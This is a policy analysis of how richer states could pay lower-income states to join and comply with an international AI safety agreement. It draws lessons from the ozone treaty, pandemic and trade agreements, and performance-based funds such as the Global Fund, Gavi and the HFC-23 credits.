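Economists have studied this problem mainly for pollution treaties. In Carraro and Siniscalco's model (1997, *International Environmental Agreements*), countries first decide separately whether to sign. The signatories then choose their pollution cuts together, while every other country acts alone. An agreement is "profitable" if each member does better than it would with no cooperation. It is "stable" if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

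In the example, any group of three to ten payers is profitable, but only a group of three is stable. The models that Carraro and Siniscalco review also tend to produce stable agreements with few members. Researchers proved this for identical countries, and simulations with unequal countries gave similar results.

*Strategies for the international protection of the environment* (Carraro, 1993), an earlier paper by the same two economists, shows that members can use transfers to bring in more countries. In some cases, transfers paid out of the gains from cooperation can bring in every country. But expanding the agreement requires some form of commitment, because a member that pays newcomers may otherwise be tempted to leave once they have joined and save the money. The 1997 paper adds that the need for commitment is weaker when countries differ.

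Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge (2008) also found, in *Can International Environmental Cooperation Be Bought?*, that payments buy more cooperation when pollution harms some countries much more than others. AI may be a favourable case, since rich economies that use AI widely could lose more money from a serious failure than poor ones. A finance ministry in a poor country might value the same protection at much less than its cost, which leaves room for a deal in which richer countries help pay.

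Barrett (1999), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, argues that when no outside authority can enforce an agreement, payments alone have "virtually no effect" on how much cooperation it can sustain. Governments can usually agree on a division of the gains that leaves everyone better off, but it is hard to make them stick to it, and a transfer only adds another promise for them to keep. Barrett says that payments under the ozone treaty replaced the problem of getting rich countries to cut their own emissions with the problem of getting them to pay for cuts elsewhere.

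One possible remedy is to make every pledge lapse if a single contributor stops paying. Each of the ten richer states would then have a reason to stay, because leaving would end the deal. Carraro and Siniscalco call this assumption "coalition unanimity" and suggest writing it into agreements. But the threat is hard to believe. If one state left, the other nine could each pay about $0.56 million and still gain $1.44 million, so they would probably make a new deal. Barrett has the same objection to models in which patient countries can sustain almost any agreement. Those models assume that the parties never renegotiate, but the parties to the ozone treaty renegotiated it several times in roughly its first decade.

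According to *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998), the number of countries that can cooperate fully ranges from fewer than three to at least 200, depending on the problem. Cooperation is often hardest where it would bring the largest gains, because members then need heavy penalties to stop free-riding, and these penalties also hurt the countries that impose them.

Bosetti, Carraro and colleagues reported a similar result from a climate simulation in *Incentives and Stability of International Climate Coalitions*. Only a coalition of all countries would choose to keep greenhouse gases below 550 parts per million, and then only under certain assumptions. No set of transfers between countries made that coalition stable. Smaller coalitions could be stable, but at best they kept concentrations to about 600 parts per million.

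These results may understate how willing countries would be to cooperate on some parts of an AI agreement. A country that cuts pollution bears the cost while everyone shares the benefit, but with common test standards, each state gains from using the same standards as its neighbours. Barrett distinguishes such coordination problems, which countries can solve without enforcement, from free-riding problems. A lower-income state might adopt a shared format for incident reports once enough others had, and would need only a little help with the cost. Paying for inspectors who mainly protect other countries looks much more like the pollution problem.

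### When the weakest state sets the level of safety

For some shared goods, the total effort matters less than the smallest contribution. Jack Hirshleifer illustrated this in 1983 with an island where each landowner builds a stretch of the sea wall. The water comes in over the lowest stretch, so raising the others does nothing. He called this a weakest-link good and contrasted it with a best-shot good, for which only the largest contribution counts. *Transnational public goods* (Arce and Sandler, 2001) discusses the milder and more common "weaker-link" and "better-shot" versions, with examples including dikes, monitoring the atmosphere and controlling computer viruses.

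Richer countries have a selfish reason to pay for a weakest-link good. Suppose nine states monitor their data centres well enough to find 90% of undeclared training runs, and a tenth state finds only 20%. A developer with something to hide would go to the tenth. Better inspectors in the other nine would add almost nothing, so those nine would do better to spend their next dollar in the tenth.

AI safety is a weakest-link good only in some respects:

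| Task | Whose effort matters most | Best use of money in lower-income states |
|---|---|---|
| Finding undeclared training runs | The weakest monitor among states with enough chips | Inspectors and meters in host states |
| Keeping dangerous models secure | The least careful advanced developer, probably in a richer state | Little, unless the state has such a developer |
| Finding dangerous abilities in a released model | The best tester | A shared testing unit |
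| Making safeguards work in all languages | The weakest language, which attackers elsewhere can use too | Local-language test sets |
| Learning from incidents | Everyone, since each report adds something | Small grants for reporting |

Nobody can hide a large training run in a state with no large data centre, so compute monitoring does not depend on that state joining. An agreement could start without most user states and still cover nearly all the sites capable of large training runs, which limits the hold-out problem. A country with several large sites would have a much stronger bargaining position and could reasonably ask for more than the cost of its inspectors.

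Best-shot tasks hardly need a transfer, because one capable state may do the work for its own benefit. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, discusses such "privileged groups", which gain enough from a public good to provide it whatever others do. In the example above, a single rich state that gained $6 million from the lower-income state's participation would pay the $5 million alone. But the paper warns that great powers acting separately may also intensify the race between them, which would reduce the safety they provide.

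### China, India and the ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol is the best-known case in which money helped to bring large developing countries into a treaty. The 1987 treaty restricted its members' trade in the controlled chemicals with non-members and gave developing countries extra time to comply, but China and India did not join. In June 1990 the parties created the Multilateral Fund, with $160 million for its first three years and up to $80 million more if further countries joined. China joined in June 1991 and India in June 1992.

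The trade restrictions were in the treaty from the start, so the order of events suggests that they were not enough by themselves, but it doesn't show that the money would have been enough without them. As more countries joined, non-members had fewer places to buy and sell the chemicals, so staying out became more costly in the same years that the fund appeared. Neither government had to say which of the two led it to join.

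Barrett thinks the trade ban and the payments worked together. A trade ban deters free-riders, but it is hard to justify imposing one on a country that has little interest in the problem and would lose from solving it. Barrett says that paying such a country's compliance costs makes the threat "fair". In the example, the state joins under a $5 million penalty with or without a transfer, but the transfer ensures that joining does not leave it poorer. In a later pamphlet, Barrett credits the treaty's success to credible sanctions combined with well-designed compliance and enforcement (*Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty*, 2009).

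The threat to restrict trade with non-members was credible because members had their own reason to carry it out. If members cut production while non-members did not, factories and sales could move to the non-members, which economists call leakage. Trade restrictions limited this. The parties could also have restricted products made using the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics, but never needed to. The small number of sanctions does not show that they were unimportant, since an effective threat does not have to be carried out.

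Rich countries also wanted the ozone treaty for themselves. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) contrasts Ronald Reagan's statement welcoming the Senate's unanimous approval of the Montreal Protocol with a later president's rejection of the Kyoto Protocol on climate, which cited harm to the American economy and a Senate vote of 95 to 0. Transfers depend on rich countries being willing to pay. If the United States, the largest of them, sees an AI agreement as it saw Kyoto, it may not believe it would receive the $2 million gain that the example assigns to each rich state.

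The comparison with AI is also limited because substitutes for many of the ozone chemicals kept the cost of joining down, whereas a state with ambitions in AI might fear that an agreement would hold it back permanently. Among lower-income states, this fear matters most for India, and a grant for safety testing would not make up for restrictions on its AI developers.

Statistical comparisons of many treaties would avoid relying on one famous case, but they can understate a fund's effect because negotiators tend to attach funds to treaties that poorer states would otherwise refuse. Suppose that within five years, 60% of developing countries ratify a costly treaty with a fund, and 80% ratify a cheap one without a fund. The fund may appear to discourage ratification even if only 30% would have ratified the costly treaty without it. A study would need to compare treaties with similar costs, or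 look at how the same countries responded before and after a fund was introduced.

The number of members is also a poor measure of what they have agreed to do. Barrett points out that a treaty can win full participation by requiring so little that no country wants to leave. Other scholars he cites suspect that governments mostly sign agreements they would have followed anyway. Money does not guarantee ratification either, since 19 countries are still outside the ozone treaty's HFC rules.

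### The unfinished annex to the Pandemic Agreement

Governments can delay a treaty by agreeing on duties before they settle the benefits, as they did with the World Health Organization (WHO) Pandemic Agreement. WHO members adopted it in May 2025 but postponed an annex on "pathogen access and benefit-sharing". Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic data of dangerous pathogens and in return receive some of the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. Governments cannot sign the agreement until the annex is finished, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts pandemic declaration, but not by consensus* (2026). The talks have stalled because developing countries are in a standoff with some rich European countries and the United States.

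The agreement already has a target for the benefits. According to *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), an article in Rebel News, a Canadian outlet critical of the agreement, each participating manufacturer would give WHO access to 20% of its production in a pandemic emergency and donate at least 10%. A company that made 100 million doses would set aside 20 million, donating at least 10 million and selling the rest at "affordable prices". The unfinished annex has to define which manufacturers count as participating.

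Much of the dispute is about whether poorer countries can rely on this promise. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) reports that more than 80 states, many of them African, proposed draft standard contracts in December 2025. Negotiators disagree over whether the annex should include complete contracts or set minimum requirements and let WHO negotiate with each manufacturer later. By July 2026 the African group and the EU had each proposed a system with legally binding contracts, but they still differed on who would hold the samples and data and when a company's duty to share benefits would begin.

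Contracts matter because making a payment more dependable can be as useful as increasing it. If a state needs $5 million to join but believes it has only a 50% chance of receiving the money, the promise is worth $2.5 million to it, and it stays out. Funders would have to promise $10 million at those odds to have the same effect as a reliable $5 million. During COVID-19, richer countries bought most of the early vaccine supply while poorer ones waited, so poorer countries have some reason to discount promises about the next pandemic.

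Negotiators missed their original deadline of May 2026, and WHO members gave them another year. After two weeks of talks that ended on 13 November, members recommitted to finishing by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reports that members claimed "significant progress" and planned three more rounds between January and March. Some delegations had seen no reason to hurry, given what was at stake, according to *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, which Ramakrishnan (2026) wrote for the advocacy group Third World Network.

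Waiting is risky for poorer countries too, because without the annex they have no right to a share of the vaccines if a pandemic starts in the meantime. But they have bargaining power because vaccine makers need samples from wherever an outbreak begins.

Lower-income states have less to withhold in AI than in pandemic control, because a user state that refuses to file incident reports causes much less trouble than a country that holds back samples of a new virus. They still have some leverage, since a host state can refuse inspectors and any state can deny an agreement the legitimacy of wide membership. User states would probably do best to bargain as a group and to settle the fund's rules in the same text as the duties. Rich countries should want this too, because leaving the fund's rules for later could prevent countries from signing an otherwise finished agreement for years.

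### Chips, models and shared profits

Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, list three kinds of benefit that could be shared: the resources needed to build AI, such as chips and data; access to finished systems; and the money that AI earns. Countries with leading developers could offer these benefits on condition that recipients follow safety rules. The value of an offer depends on the recipient and on whether members can keep outsiders from getting the same thing.

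| Inducement | Can members withhold it from outsiders? | Who would want it most |
|---|---|---|
| Money for compliance costs | Yes | User states, and any state with a small budget |
| Advanced chips | Mostly, while few companies make them | States that have or plan data centres |
| Paid access to models | Yes, but a rival country's companies may sell theirs | States that cannot already buy it |
| Open models | No, once a developer has published them | States with engineers who can adapt them |
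| A share of AI profits | Yes | Any state willing to wait for uncertain income |

Withholding a benefit, such as AI chips, from non-members helps to solve the free-rider problem. All states benefit from a lower risk of an AI disaster, including those that did nothing to reduce it, but only members would get the chips. Carraro and Siniscalco propose a similar approach for pollution treaties, combining them with cooperation on technology, whose benefits go mainly to those who sign.

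Tying membership to shared technology can shut out countries that want to join late. The technology gives members an advantage over their competitors, which shrinks as more countries get it. In one of the models that Carraro and Siniscalco discuss, members therefore prefer to stop admitting countries that would like to join. Chips are even harder to share widely than knowledge because factories can make only a limited number. The first members of an AI agreement might lose interest in enlarging it by the time the poorest states are ready to apply.

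Whether an offer of chip access leaves a state better off depends on whether it could already buy chips. Suppose a host state's cost and benefit are still $8 million and $3 million, and chip access is worth $6 million a year to it. If export controls had blocked its access, joining makes it $1 million better off than before, without any cash transfer. If it could previously buy chips freely and members now threaten to stop sales, it still joins, but ends up $5 million worse off than before. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, with its import ban on uncertified states, would therefore be a reward for some countries and a threat to others.

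The right to import chips is worth little to the many user states that lack the reliable electricity or trained engineers to run them. Suppose such a state would have to pay $1 million a year for an authority and its reports, and expects $0.6 million in benefits. A grant of $0.4 million would cover the shortfall, but access to chips it can't use would cover none of it. The state could also use cash to pay salaries, whereas it would have to sell chips first. The cheapest package might therefore offer chips to states that want to build data centres and small grants to the rest.

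A user state that accepts enough chips also becomes a host, which raises its compliance cost because it must register the site and admit inspectors. If a $6 million benefit brings $2 million in new monitoring costs, it is worth only $4 million. Dennis and colleagues worry more generally that benefit-sharing could spread dangerous capabilities. An agreement that gives its members chips would need to provide for monitoring those chips.

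Access to models carries less risk of this kind, since the company keeps the model and can stop serving a customer. But the offer may be worth very little because, as Dennis and colleagues note, ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama were already available in most countries. A government might still value lower prices, help with local languages or early access for its hospitals. A threat to cut off existing access would be more powerful, but it would hurt people who had no say in their government's decision.

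A share of AI profits could become much larger than any compliance grant if AI greatly increases growth. It might be paid as cash, company shares or a development fund. But if profits are lower than expected, a state could be left with permanent duties and no payment. A poor government would probably prefer a fixed grant for its inspectors plus a share of the profits.

A 1957 treaty on fur seals required the United States and the Soviet Union to give Canada and Japan 15% of their annual harvest of pelts, according to FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered*. In exchange, hunting was no longer open to anyone who could reach the seals. Because the payment came from the resource that the treaty protected, the payers had less reason to feel that they were giving something away. Preventing an AI disaster produces no revenue to share, so negotiators would have to take the money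 from AI profits that companies might have earned without any agreement.

Dennis and colleagues also raise the possibility of coercion, since a state that runs its public services on another country's chips and models may find it hard to vote against that country later. Many developing countries want AI capacity partly to avoid such dependence, so they might prefer a smaller inducement from a shared fund in which they had votes to a larger one from a single government.

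### Excluding non-members from trade

A ban on selling chips to non-members would resemble the ozone treaty's trade restrictions. Members would have a similar motive to enforce it, because strict rules in some countries could push developers to train models elsewhere. Under Barrett's conditions, the ban would work only if it hurt non-members more than members and members were willing to carry it out.

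Both conditions hold for a small lower-income state that wants to host data centres. Chip companies would lose little business by not selling to it, and it could not make the chips itself. The ban is less credible against a large market such as India, where exporters would lose much more business and would lobby against it. The ban also depends on the main suppliers acting together. If the United States refused to sell and China offered its own chips, the penalty would shrink to the difference in quality and price between American and Chinese chips.

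Competing offers may well become common. When Carraro and Siniscalco let countries form more than one agreement, the models generally produced several groups rather than one that included every country. The same could happen if an American-led group and China's World AI Cooperation Organization each offered technology to new members. Lower-income states would get better terms, but might choose the group with lighter safety duties. Suppose the first group offers chips worth $6 million with duties that cost $8 million, and the second offers chips worth $4 million with duties that cost $1 million. A country would lose $2 million by joining the first and gain $3 million by joining the second, so the first would have to add $5 million in cash to match the second.

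A trade ban could also face a legal challenge. Barrett thought the ozone restrictions probably conflicted with world trade law's rule against discrimination, although no country had yet complained when he wrote. Governments might defend a chip ban as a security measure, but that defence sounds weak when the target is a poor country that has not filed its incident reports. For most user states, a ban would be both unfair and pointless, since they buy few advanced chips. Spending a few hundred thousand dollars a year on each of them would be a much cheaper way to get their cooperation.

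## How cost-sharing affects compliance after joining

A state that has joined an AI agreement may still fail to comply. Money can solve the problem if the state has no inspectors, but a grant for inspectors may change very little if the state benefits from ignoring violations. Lawyers and political scientists have disagreed since the early 1990s about which of these causes explains most broken treaty promises.

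### Lack of capacity or lack of punishment

Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue in *On Compliance* that governments only infrequently break treaties on purpose. They admit that nobody can measure how well states comply in general, but they adopt a tendency to comply as a working assumption for three reasons: recalculating the costs and benefits of every promise takes officials' time, governments rarely sign treaties that go against their interests, and officials feel bound by the law. They usually attribute noncompliance to unclear wording, a lack of capacity or the time that large changes take.

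The capacity a state needs to comply with a treaty depends on what the treaty requires. Any government, however poor, can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, but making private companies cut their pollution takes laws, regulators, technical staff and money. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, only about half of its members had fully reported their use of CFCs. A group of experts found that most of the others were developing countries that could not do so without technical help.

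Most AI duties also involve controlling private companies, which rich states can struggle to do too. Chayes and Chayes note that Iraq's nuclear weapons programme bought from suppliers in the United States and West Germany, two countries with relatively strong export controls. Chip smugglers could exploit similar gaps in export controls.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that states mostly comply with treaties, but think this is because they mostly sign easy ones. They compare this to a school orchestra that rehearses less but makes no more mistakes than before, perhaps because it has switched to easier music. They measure a treaty's difficulty by its "depth", meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

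In one model, two countries each charge tariffs of 100%. An agreement to cut tariffs by 5% holds if each country would respond to cheating by abandoning the agreement for two periods. Deeper cuts make cheating more tempting, so they need longer retaliation. Even if retaliation lasted forever, the largest cut the two countries could sustain would be about 37%. That figure depends on the model's payoffs and 5% interest rate, but the general point that a more demanding agreement needs a larger penalty does not.

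Downs and colleagues class the Montreal Protocol as a treaty that was easy to comply with, citing research that found companies were already prepared to make the required cuts. That is more accurate for the treaty's early years than for the complete phase-outs that followed. Their stronger examples are of countries that could afford to comply. In several fisheries agreements, the main violators were developed states that could have monitored their own boats but saw little reason to restrain them while others overfished.

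The history of oil tanker rules gives some support to both sides. From 1954 to 1978, an international regime limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, but they discharged many times the legal amount. Governments then required separate ballast tanks, which inspectors could easily see, and compliance became almost perfect. Greater visibility clearly helped, but Downs and colleagues point out that ports could also detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. An AI agreement could similarly require meters that an inspector can find in minutes, although those meters could still give false readings.

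### What each side predicts about a fund

If Chayes and Chayes are right, a fund should improve compliance most in states that are willing but poor. Overdue reports, for example, should start arriving once the fund pays for staff to write them. If Downs and colleagues are right, the fund should help with easy duties but do little for demanding ones, unless a state that cheats loses something it values. The fund can impose such a loss if it is prepared to withhold the grant.

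For most AI duties, the grant would probably be too small to deter serious cheating. Suppose a host state receives $2 million a year for inspectors. A company offers it investment worth $10 million to ignore an undeclared training run, and the chance of detection is 50%. Losing the grant for three years would cost the state $6 million, so the expected penalty is only $3 million. If the state would also lose access to chips worth $6 million a year over those three years, the expected penalty rises to $12 million, which is more than the investment is worth.

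The two explanations are therefore compatible. A user state that doesn't file incident reports most likely needs an official to write them, and threatening it would achieve little. A host state that has trained inspectors but profits from hiding something needs a reason to send them in. A fund would waste money if it treated the host state's problem as a lack of capacity, and it would punish the user state for being poor if it treated the missing reports as cheating.

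### Three ways to tie duties to money

A treaty can link a duty to its funding before the state acts, while the state is deciding how much to promise, or after the state has fulfilled the duty.

| Arrangement | Example | What happens if the money does not come |
|---|---|---|
| The duty starts once support arrives | WTO Trade Facilitation Agreement | The state can ask for more time |
| Part of a pledge depends on finance | Paris Agreement | The state carries out only the unconditional part |
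| Continued payment depends on results | Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria | The state may already have spent its own money |

The World Trade Organization's Trade Facilitation Agreement, in force since February 2017, simplifies customs procedures. Developing countries sort its provisions into three categories, as eTrade for all explains. They must apply Category A provisions immediately and can apply Category B provisions later. They can also delay Category C provisions and ask for help building the capacity to apply them.

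A country that still cannot carry out a duty when it falls due can notify the agreement's committee, and a group of experts examines its claim. Under the WTO's *Article 18*, other members cannot bring a legal dispute over the matter until the committee has met to consider the experts' recommendation. The legal scholar Maureen Irish suggests that other agreements could adopt this approach.

WTO members have committed to implementing much more of the Trade Facilitation Agreement over time. tralac's *WTO members take stock of progress on implementing Trade Facilitation Agreement* gave an early overall "rate of implementation commitments" of 60.4%, and 21.6% for the least developed countries. Freight News' *Members discuss proposals under 2026 review of Trade Facilitation Agreement* (2026) reported an overall rate of 89% by June 2026. Freight News' *Members advance work on 2026 review of Trade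 Facilitation Agreement* (2026) reported that developing and least developed members together had reached 83.7% in February. But the WTO calculates these rates solely from what members notify, so they show what governments have committed to do. Nobody has independently checked that every customs office does it.

The record on funding is weaker. WTO's *Update on ratifications and notifications* (2026) counts 1,144 Category C measures in 97 countries:

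- 298 have an arrangement with a donor.
- 153 have none.
- 33 went ahead with the country's own money.
- For the other 660, more than half of the total, the WTO does not know.

Of the 484 measures with a known status, 62% have a donor. The share among all measures could be much higher or lower, so this figure is a poor basis for judging whether rich countries have kept their commitments.

By June 2026, 52 WTO members had asked for extensions covering 386 measures. The most common subject was the "single window", one place where traders submit all their documents. It requires several agencies to connect their computer systems, as a chip register would. WTO's *Trade Facilitation Agreement Definitive Implementation Dates* (2025) lists six Category C measures that were due in Bangladesh on 30 June 2026. Bangladesh was among seven members that notified the June meeting of extensions. Some of the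 duties that Samoa needs support to meet are not due until December 2040.

Although members have the flexibility to delay, 23 of them carried out 159 measures an average of 20 months ahead of schedule. Half of these measures were in Category C. Better customs procedures benefit the country that adopts them, so governments have their own reasons to act early.

Inspecting a foreign company's data centre benefits the host less than setting up a single window does, so a state might be willing to wait for money that never comes. The delay would also be more dangerous, because developers could train models unobserved for years, whereas a late single window mostly harms the country's own traders. An AI agreement could let user states wait for support but require large data centres to have working meters before opening. The fund would then need to pay for host states first.

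### Pledges that depend on finance

Under the Paris Agreement, each country sets its own climate target, and many developing countries have divided theirs into an unconditional part and a part that depends on international support. In 2021 Ethiopia pledged to keep its 2030 emissions almost 69% below the level it otherwise expected. Of this, 14 percentage points were unconditional and the remaining 55 or so depended on support.

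The conditional parts of pledges are large worldwide too. The UN Environment Programme's Emissions Gap Report for 2024 estimated that global emissions in 2030 would be about 55 billion tonnes if countries fulfilled only their unconditional pledges, and about 51 billion if they also fulfilled the conditional ones. Roughly 4 billion tonnes of yearly cuts depend on conditions such as finance.

That climate finance arrived late. By the OECD's count, developed countries provided and mobilised $83.3 billion in 2020, short of their $100 billion goal, which they first exceeded in 2022 with $115.9 billion. Nobody can say how many conditional pledges the extra money activated, because many countries never specified how much they needed or for what. A donor and a recipient can therefore disagree about whether the donor paid enough without either being clearly wrong.

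This vagueness is tolerable in an agreement that lets countries choose their own targets, but it would not work for AI inspections, because other governments need to know whether anyone is inspecting a particular site. A conditional AI pledge should state how much money the country needs and what it will do in return, so that both sides can tell who failed to deliver. For example, a state might promise to inspect its three largest data centres twice a year from January if it receives $1.5 million by the previous October.

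### Payment by results at the Global Fund

The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, a model for the proposed UN AI fund, was one of the first large health funders to link payments to performance. In its first decade, a typical grant lasted five years. The Global Fund approved money for about the first two years, rated the programme and then decided whether to pay for the other three.

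In a 2013 paper in *The Lancet Global Health*, Victoria Fan and colleagues examined 508 grants from 2003 to 2012. Programmes with better ratings were more likely to receive some money in the second phase, but the ratings had no association with how much they received. A health ministry therefore had a reason to avoid failing but little financial reason to do very well. Outsiders could not reproduce the ratings because officials used their own judgement and the underlying data were not public.

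The choice of evaluator also seems to have affected scores. Steven Radelet and Bilal Siddiqi analysed the scores of 140 Global Fund programmes in *The Lancet* in 2007 and found that those evaluated by the accounting firm KPMG scored lower on average than others. KPMG may have been stricter or may have had harder cases, but either way a score did not measure only the programme.

These findings concern the effect of tying money to ratings, which is much harder to isolate than the effect of the Global Fund's medicines. They do not mean that the medicines failed to save lives. The findings also date from before the fund changed how it allocates grants.

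Gavi, the vaccine alliance, paid governments $20 for each additional child they immunised, based on official reports. In a 2008 *Lancet* paper, Stephen Lim and colleagues compared those reports with household surveys. Governments had reported immunising 13.9 million additional children, but the surveys suggested 7.4 million. By that estimate, Gavi owed about $150 million, not the $290 million implied by the official figures. Some of the gap may have come from poor record-keeping rather than fraud, but having someone other than the recipient do the counting would address either problem.

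AI evaluation lacks even an equivalent of the household survey, in which a surveyor can ask to see a child's vaccination card. Two competent teams can test the same model and disagree about whether it is dangerous.

### The International Health Regulations

The 2005 International Health Regulations are an example of a treaty that requires monitoring but provides no dedicated fund. They require nearly every country to be able to detect outbreaks, assess them within 48 hours and notify WHO within another 24 hours if an event may be an international emergency. This takes laboratories, trained epidemiologists and a reporting system that reaches remote districts. The regulations call for governments to cooperate in raising money but do not specify who pays.

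States had five years, from June 2007 to June 2012, to build these capacities. Only about a fifth said they had done so by the deadline, and most of the others asked for two more years. By November 2014, after the extended deadline, 64 of the 196 parties, about a third, had reported success. Another 81 had asked for a second extension, and 48 had not told WHO what they intended to do.

These shares are based on governments' self-reports, so the real figures may have been lower. The West African Ebola epidemic showed how harmful these gaps could be. The first patient probably fell ill in Guinea in December 2013, and the virus spread for about three months before Guinea notified WHO of an Ebola outbreak in March 2014.

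The case fits the capacity explanation well. Most governments want to know about epidemics on their own territory, so few would choose to be unable to detect one. Incentives still played a part, because a country that reports an outbreak can lose trade and tourism. A dedicated fund might have helped with laboratories, but it would not have removed this reason not to report. The low success rate does not prove that the lack of a fund was the cause, since some countries also lacked political stability or enough trained doctors to hire.

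Governments have since tried to fill the gap. The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank hosts, has offered grants for surveillance and laboratories since 2022. Amendments to the regulations that took effect in September 2025, 18 years after the original duties began, added a mechanism to coordinate finance.

Countries would have less self-interest in complying with an AI agreement than with a health agreement. A health ministry uses its laboratory every week for ordinary diseases, but a compute-monitoring office in a user state might have nothing to do for years, which would make it a likely target for a finance minister looking for savings.

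### Credits that rewarded making more HFC-23

HFC-23, a waste gas from making the refrigerant HCFC-22, warms the climate thousands of times as much per tonne as carbon dioxide. Under the Clean Development Mechanism of the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty that preceded the Paris Agreement, factories in developing countries could burn the gas and sell credits for the emissions they avoided. Companies and governments in rich countries bought the credits to help meet their own emissions targets.

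The mechanism counted each tonne of HFC-23 as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Suppose a factory made 10,000 tonnes of refrigerant and produced 3% as much HFC-23 as waste, or 300 tonnes. Burning the gas would earn 3.5 million credits, worth €35 million at an illustrative price of €10 each. A factory that ran its process more carefully and kept the waste to 1% would earn less than €12 million. Burning the gas cost little, so the more careful factory would make less money.

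Michael Wara warned in *Nature* in 2007 that factories could earn nearly twice as much from the credits as from selling the refrigerant. He estimated that buyers would pay about €4.7 billion for emissions cuts, when paying for the equipment directly would have cost less than €100 million. The 19 registered projects produced about half of all the mechanism's credits in its early years.

The mechanism's designers had anticipated part of the danger. They admitted only factories that had operated before the credits existed, and capped both the refrigerant output and the waste rate that could earn credits. But factories still had an incentive to produce up to those caps, even if they could have kept waste lower.

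Lambert Schneider, a German researcher, and the campaign group CDM Watch used the factories' own monitoring reports, which the mechanism made public, to compare production when a factory could earn credits with production when it could not. Some factories made less waste gas while they could not earn credits and more once they could again. In 2010 CDM Watch asked the mechanism's board to change the rules. The board suspended the method for calculating credits while it investigated, and in 2011 it reduced the maximum waste rate from 3% to 1%. The European Union, the largest buyer, stopped accepting the credits in its carbon market in 2013.

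Without buyers, factories had less reason to burn the gas. India ordered its producers in 2016 to destroy it at their own expense, and the Montreal Protocol's HFC rules have required parties to do so as far as practicable since 2020. Yet Kieran Stanley and colleagues reported in *Nature Communications* in 2020 that global emissions had reached a record of about 15,900 tonnes in 2018, although China and India had reported large reductions. A correct price would have prevented the original abuse, but only a lasting legal duty and outside measurements can deal with emissions after the payments end.

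### CFC-11 from eastern China

CFC-11 is an ozone-destroying chemical that manufacturers used in insulating foam. The Multilateral Fund agreed to pay China $150 million to shut down its CFC production. China reported that it had ended production in 2007, and the rest of the world was supposed to stop by 2010.

In 2018, Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that the decline of CFC-11 in the atmosphere had slowed by about half after 2012, when scientists had expected it to stay steady or speed up. They estimated that yearly emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, and that the source was probably in eastern Asia. The best explanation was that somebody was producing the chemical again.

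Two further investigations linked the rise in emissions to China. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, contacted foam companies there, and 18 of them admitted to using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternative. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues combined measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan with models of the wind. They traced an increase of about 7,000 tonnes a year to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces. This explained at least 40% to 60% of the global rise. The rest may have come from places that no station could observe well.

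The Chinese government inspected factories, prosecuted some offenders and expanded its own monitoring. Emissions then fell quickly. Two studies in *Nature* in 2021 found that global emissions had dropped by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, and that emissions from eastern China had returned to their pre-2013 level.

The closures the Fund paid for removed far more production than later reappeared, and the measurements do not show whether any factory that had taken the Fund's money restarted. But paying to close one factory does not stop someone else from opening another, and the inspectors who certify the closure may not come back six years later.

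The case does not settle the dispute over compliance. Downs and colleagues could point to companies that broke the rules for profit in a country with a capable government. Chayes and Chayes could reply that exposure, discussion and domestic enforcement largely solved the problem without trade sanctions. China cared about its reputation in the ozone treaty and gained little from a few illegal foam producers, but it might defend a secret AI project much harder.

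### Paying for AI tests and inspections

A flat payment for each evaluation would recreate the incentive behind the HFC-23 credits. Suppose a fund pays $100,000 per model, roughly the cost of a thorough set of repeated benchmark tests. A unit could run one old question-and-answer benchmark for $1,000 and keep the other $99,000. It could earn more by counting ten slightly different versions of a model as ten models. It might then report more evaluations than any other unit in the world while learning almost nothing about the models it tested.

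The fund could reduce this problem by paying for recorded costs up to a limit and by agreeing in advance which models need testing. It should also ask for the full record of each test, including failed attempts. However, a unit that is reimbursed for its costs gains nothing by finding a cheaper method. Letting it keep part of any saving for further tests would help, as long as someone else confirms that the cheaper method still finds the same dangers.

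Paying only for good results would discourage states from reporting incidents. If a state receives $1 million for every year without a serious AI incident, it loses that money by reporting one. Its testers would have an incentive to ask easy questions, and its hospitals to record AI failures as software updates. A fund should pay the same for a report whether or not it identifies a danger, and pay extra to investigate any danger found.

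Rewarding activities is safer, but a state can collect the money without improving anything. The training milestones that the UN Secretary-General suggested for debt swaps have this weakness. A reasonable mixture would give each national team a basic grant for staff, plus a smaller payment if outsiders can reproduce its work.

Funding can also stop while a state's obligations continue, because the support was temporary or contributors paid late. If a host state lost the $0.5 million a year it receives for inspections, a strict treaty would put it in breach because a contributor had not paid. The customs agreement's approach would excuse the state until support resumed. In an AI treaty, that would let one large contributor stop inspections in other countries by withholding its dues.

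Charging the data centre's operator would avoid both outcomes. For the $40 million site in the earlier example, $0.5 million a year is 1.25% of the construction cost, which a commercial operator could probably afford. The treaty could require operators to pay if the fund does not, and allow the excuse only for duties where there is no company to charge, such as incident reporting in a user state. A public university's computing centre would still need help paying.

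### Independent checks and hidden computing

In all these cases, self-reporting failed to catch the worst problems. It took household surveys to find them at Gavi and air samples to find them under the ozone treaty. The HFC-23 factories reported their own data, but outsiders had to notice the pattern in it. An AI fund should therefore set aside money for checks that neither the recipient nor the fund's grant officers control. If the fund pays for 200 evaluations a year at $100,000 each, repeating a random 5% would add $1 million to the $20 million cost of the evaluations. A unit would not know in advance which of its evaluations would be repeated.

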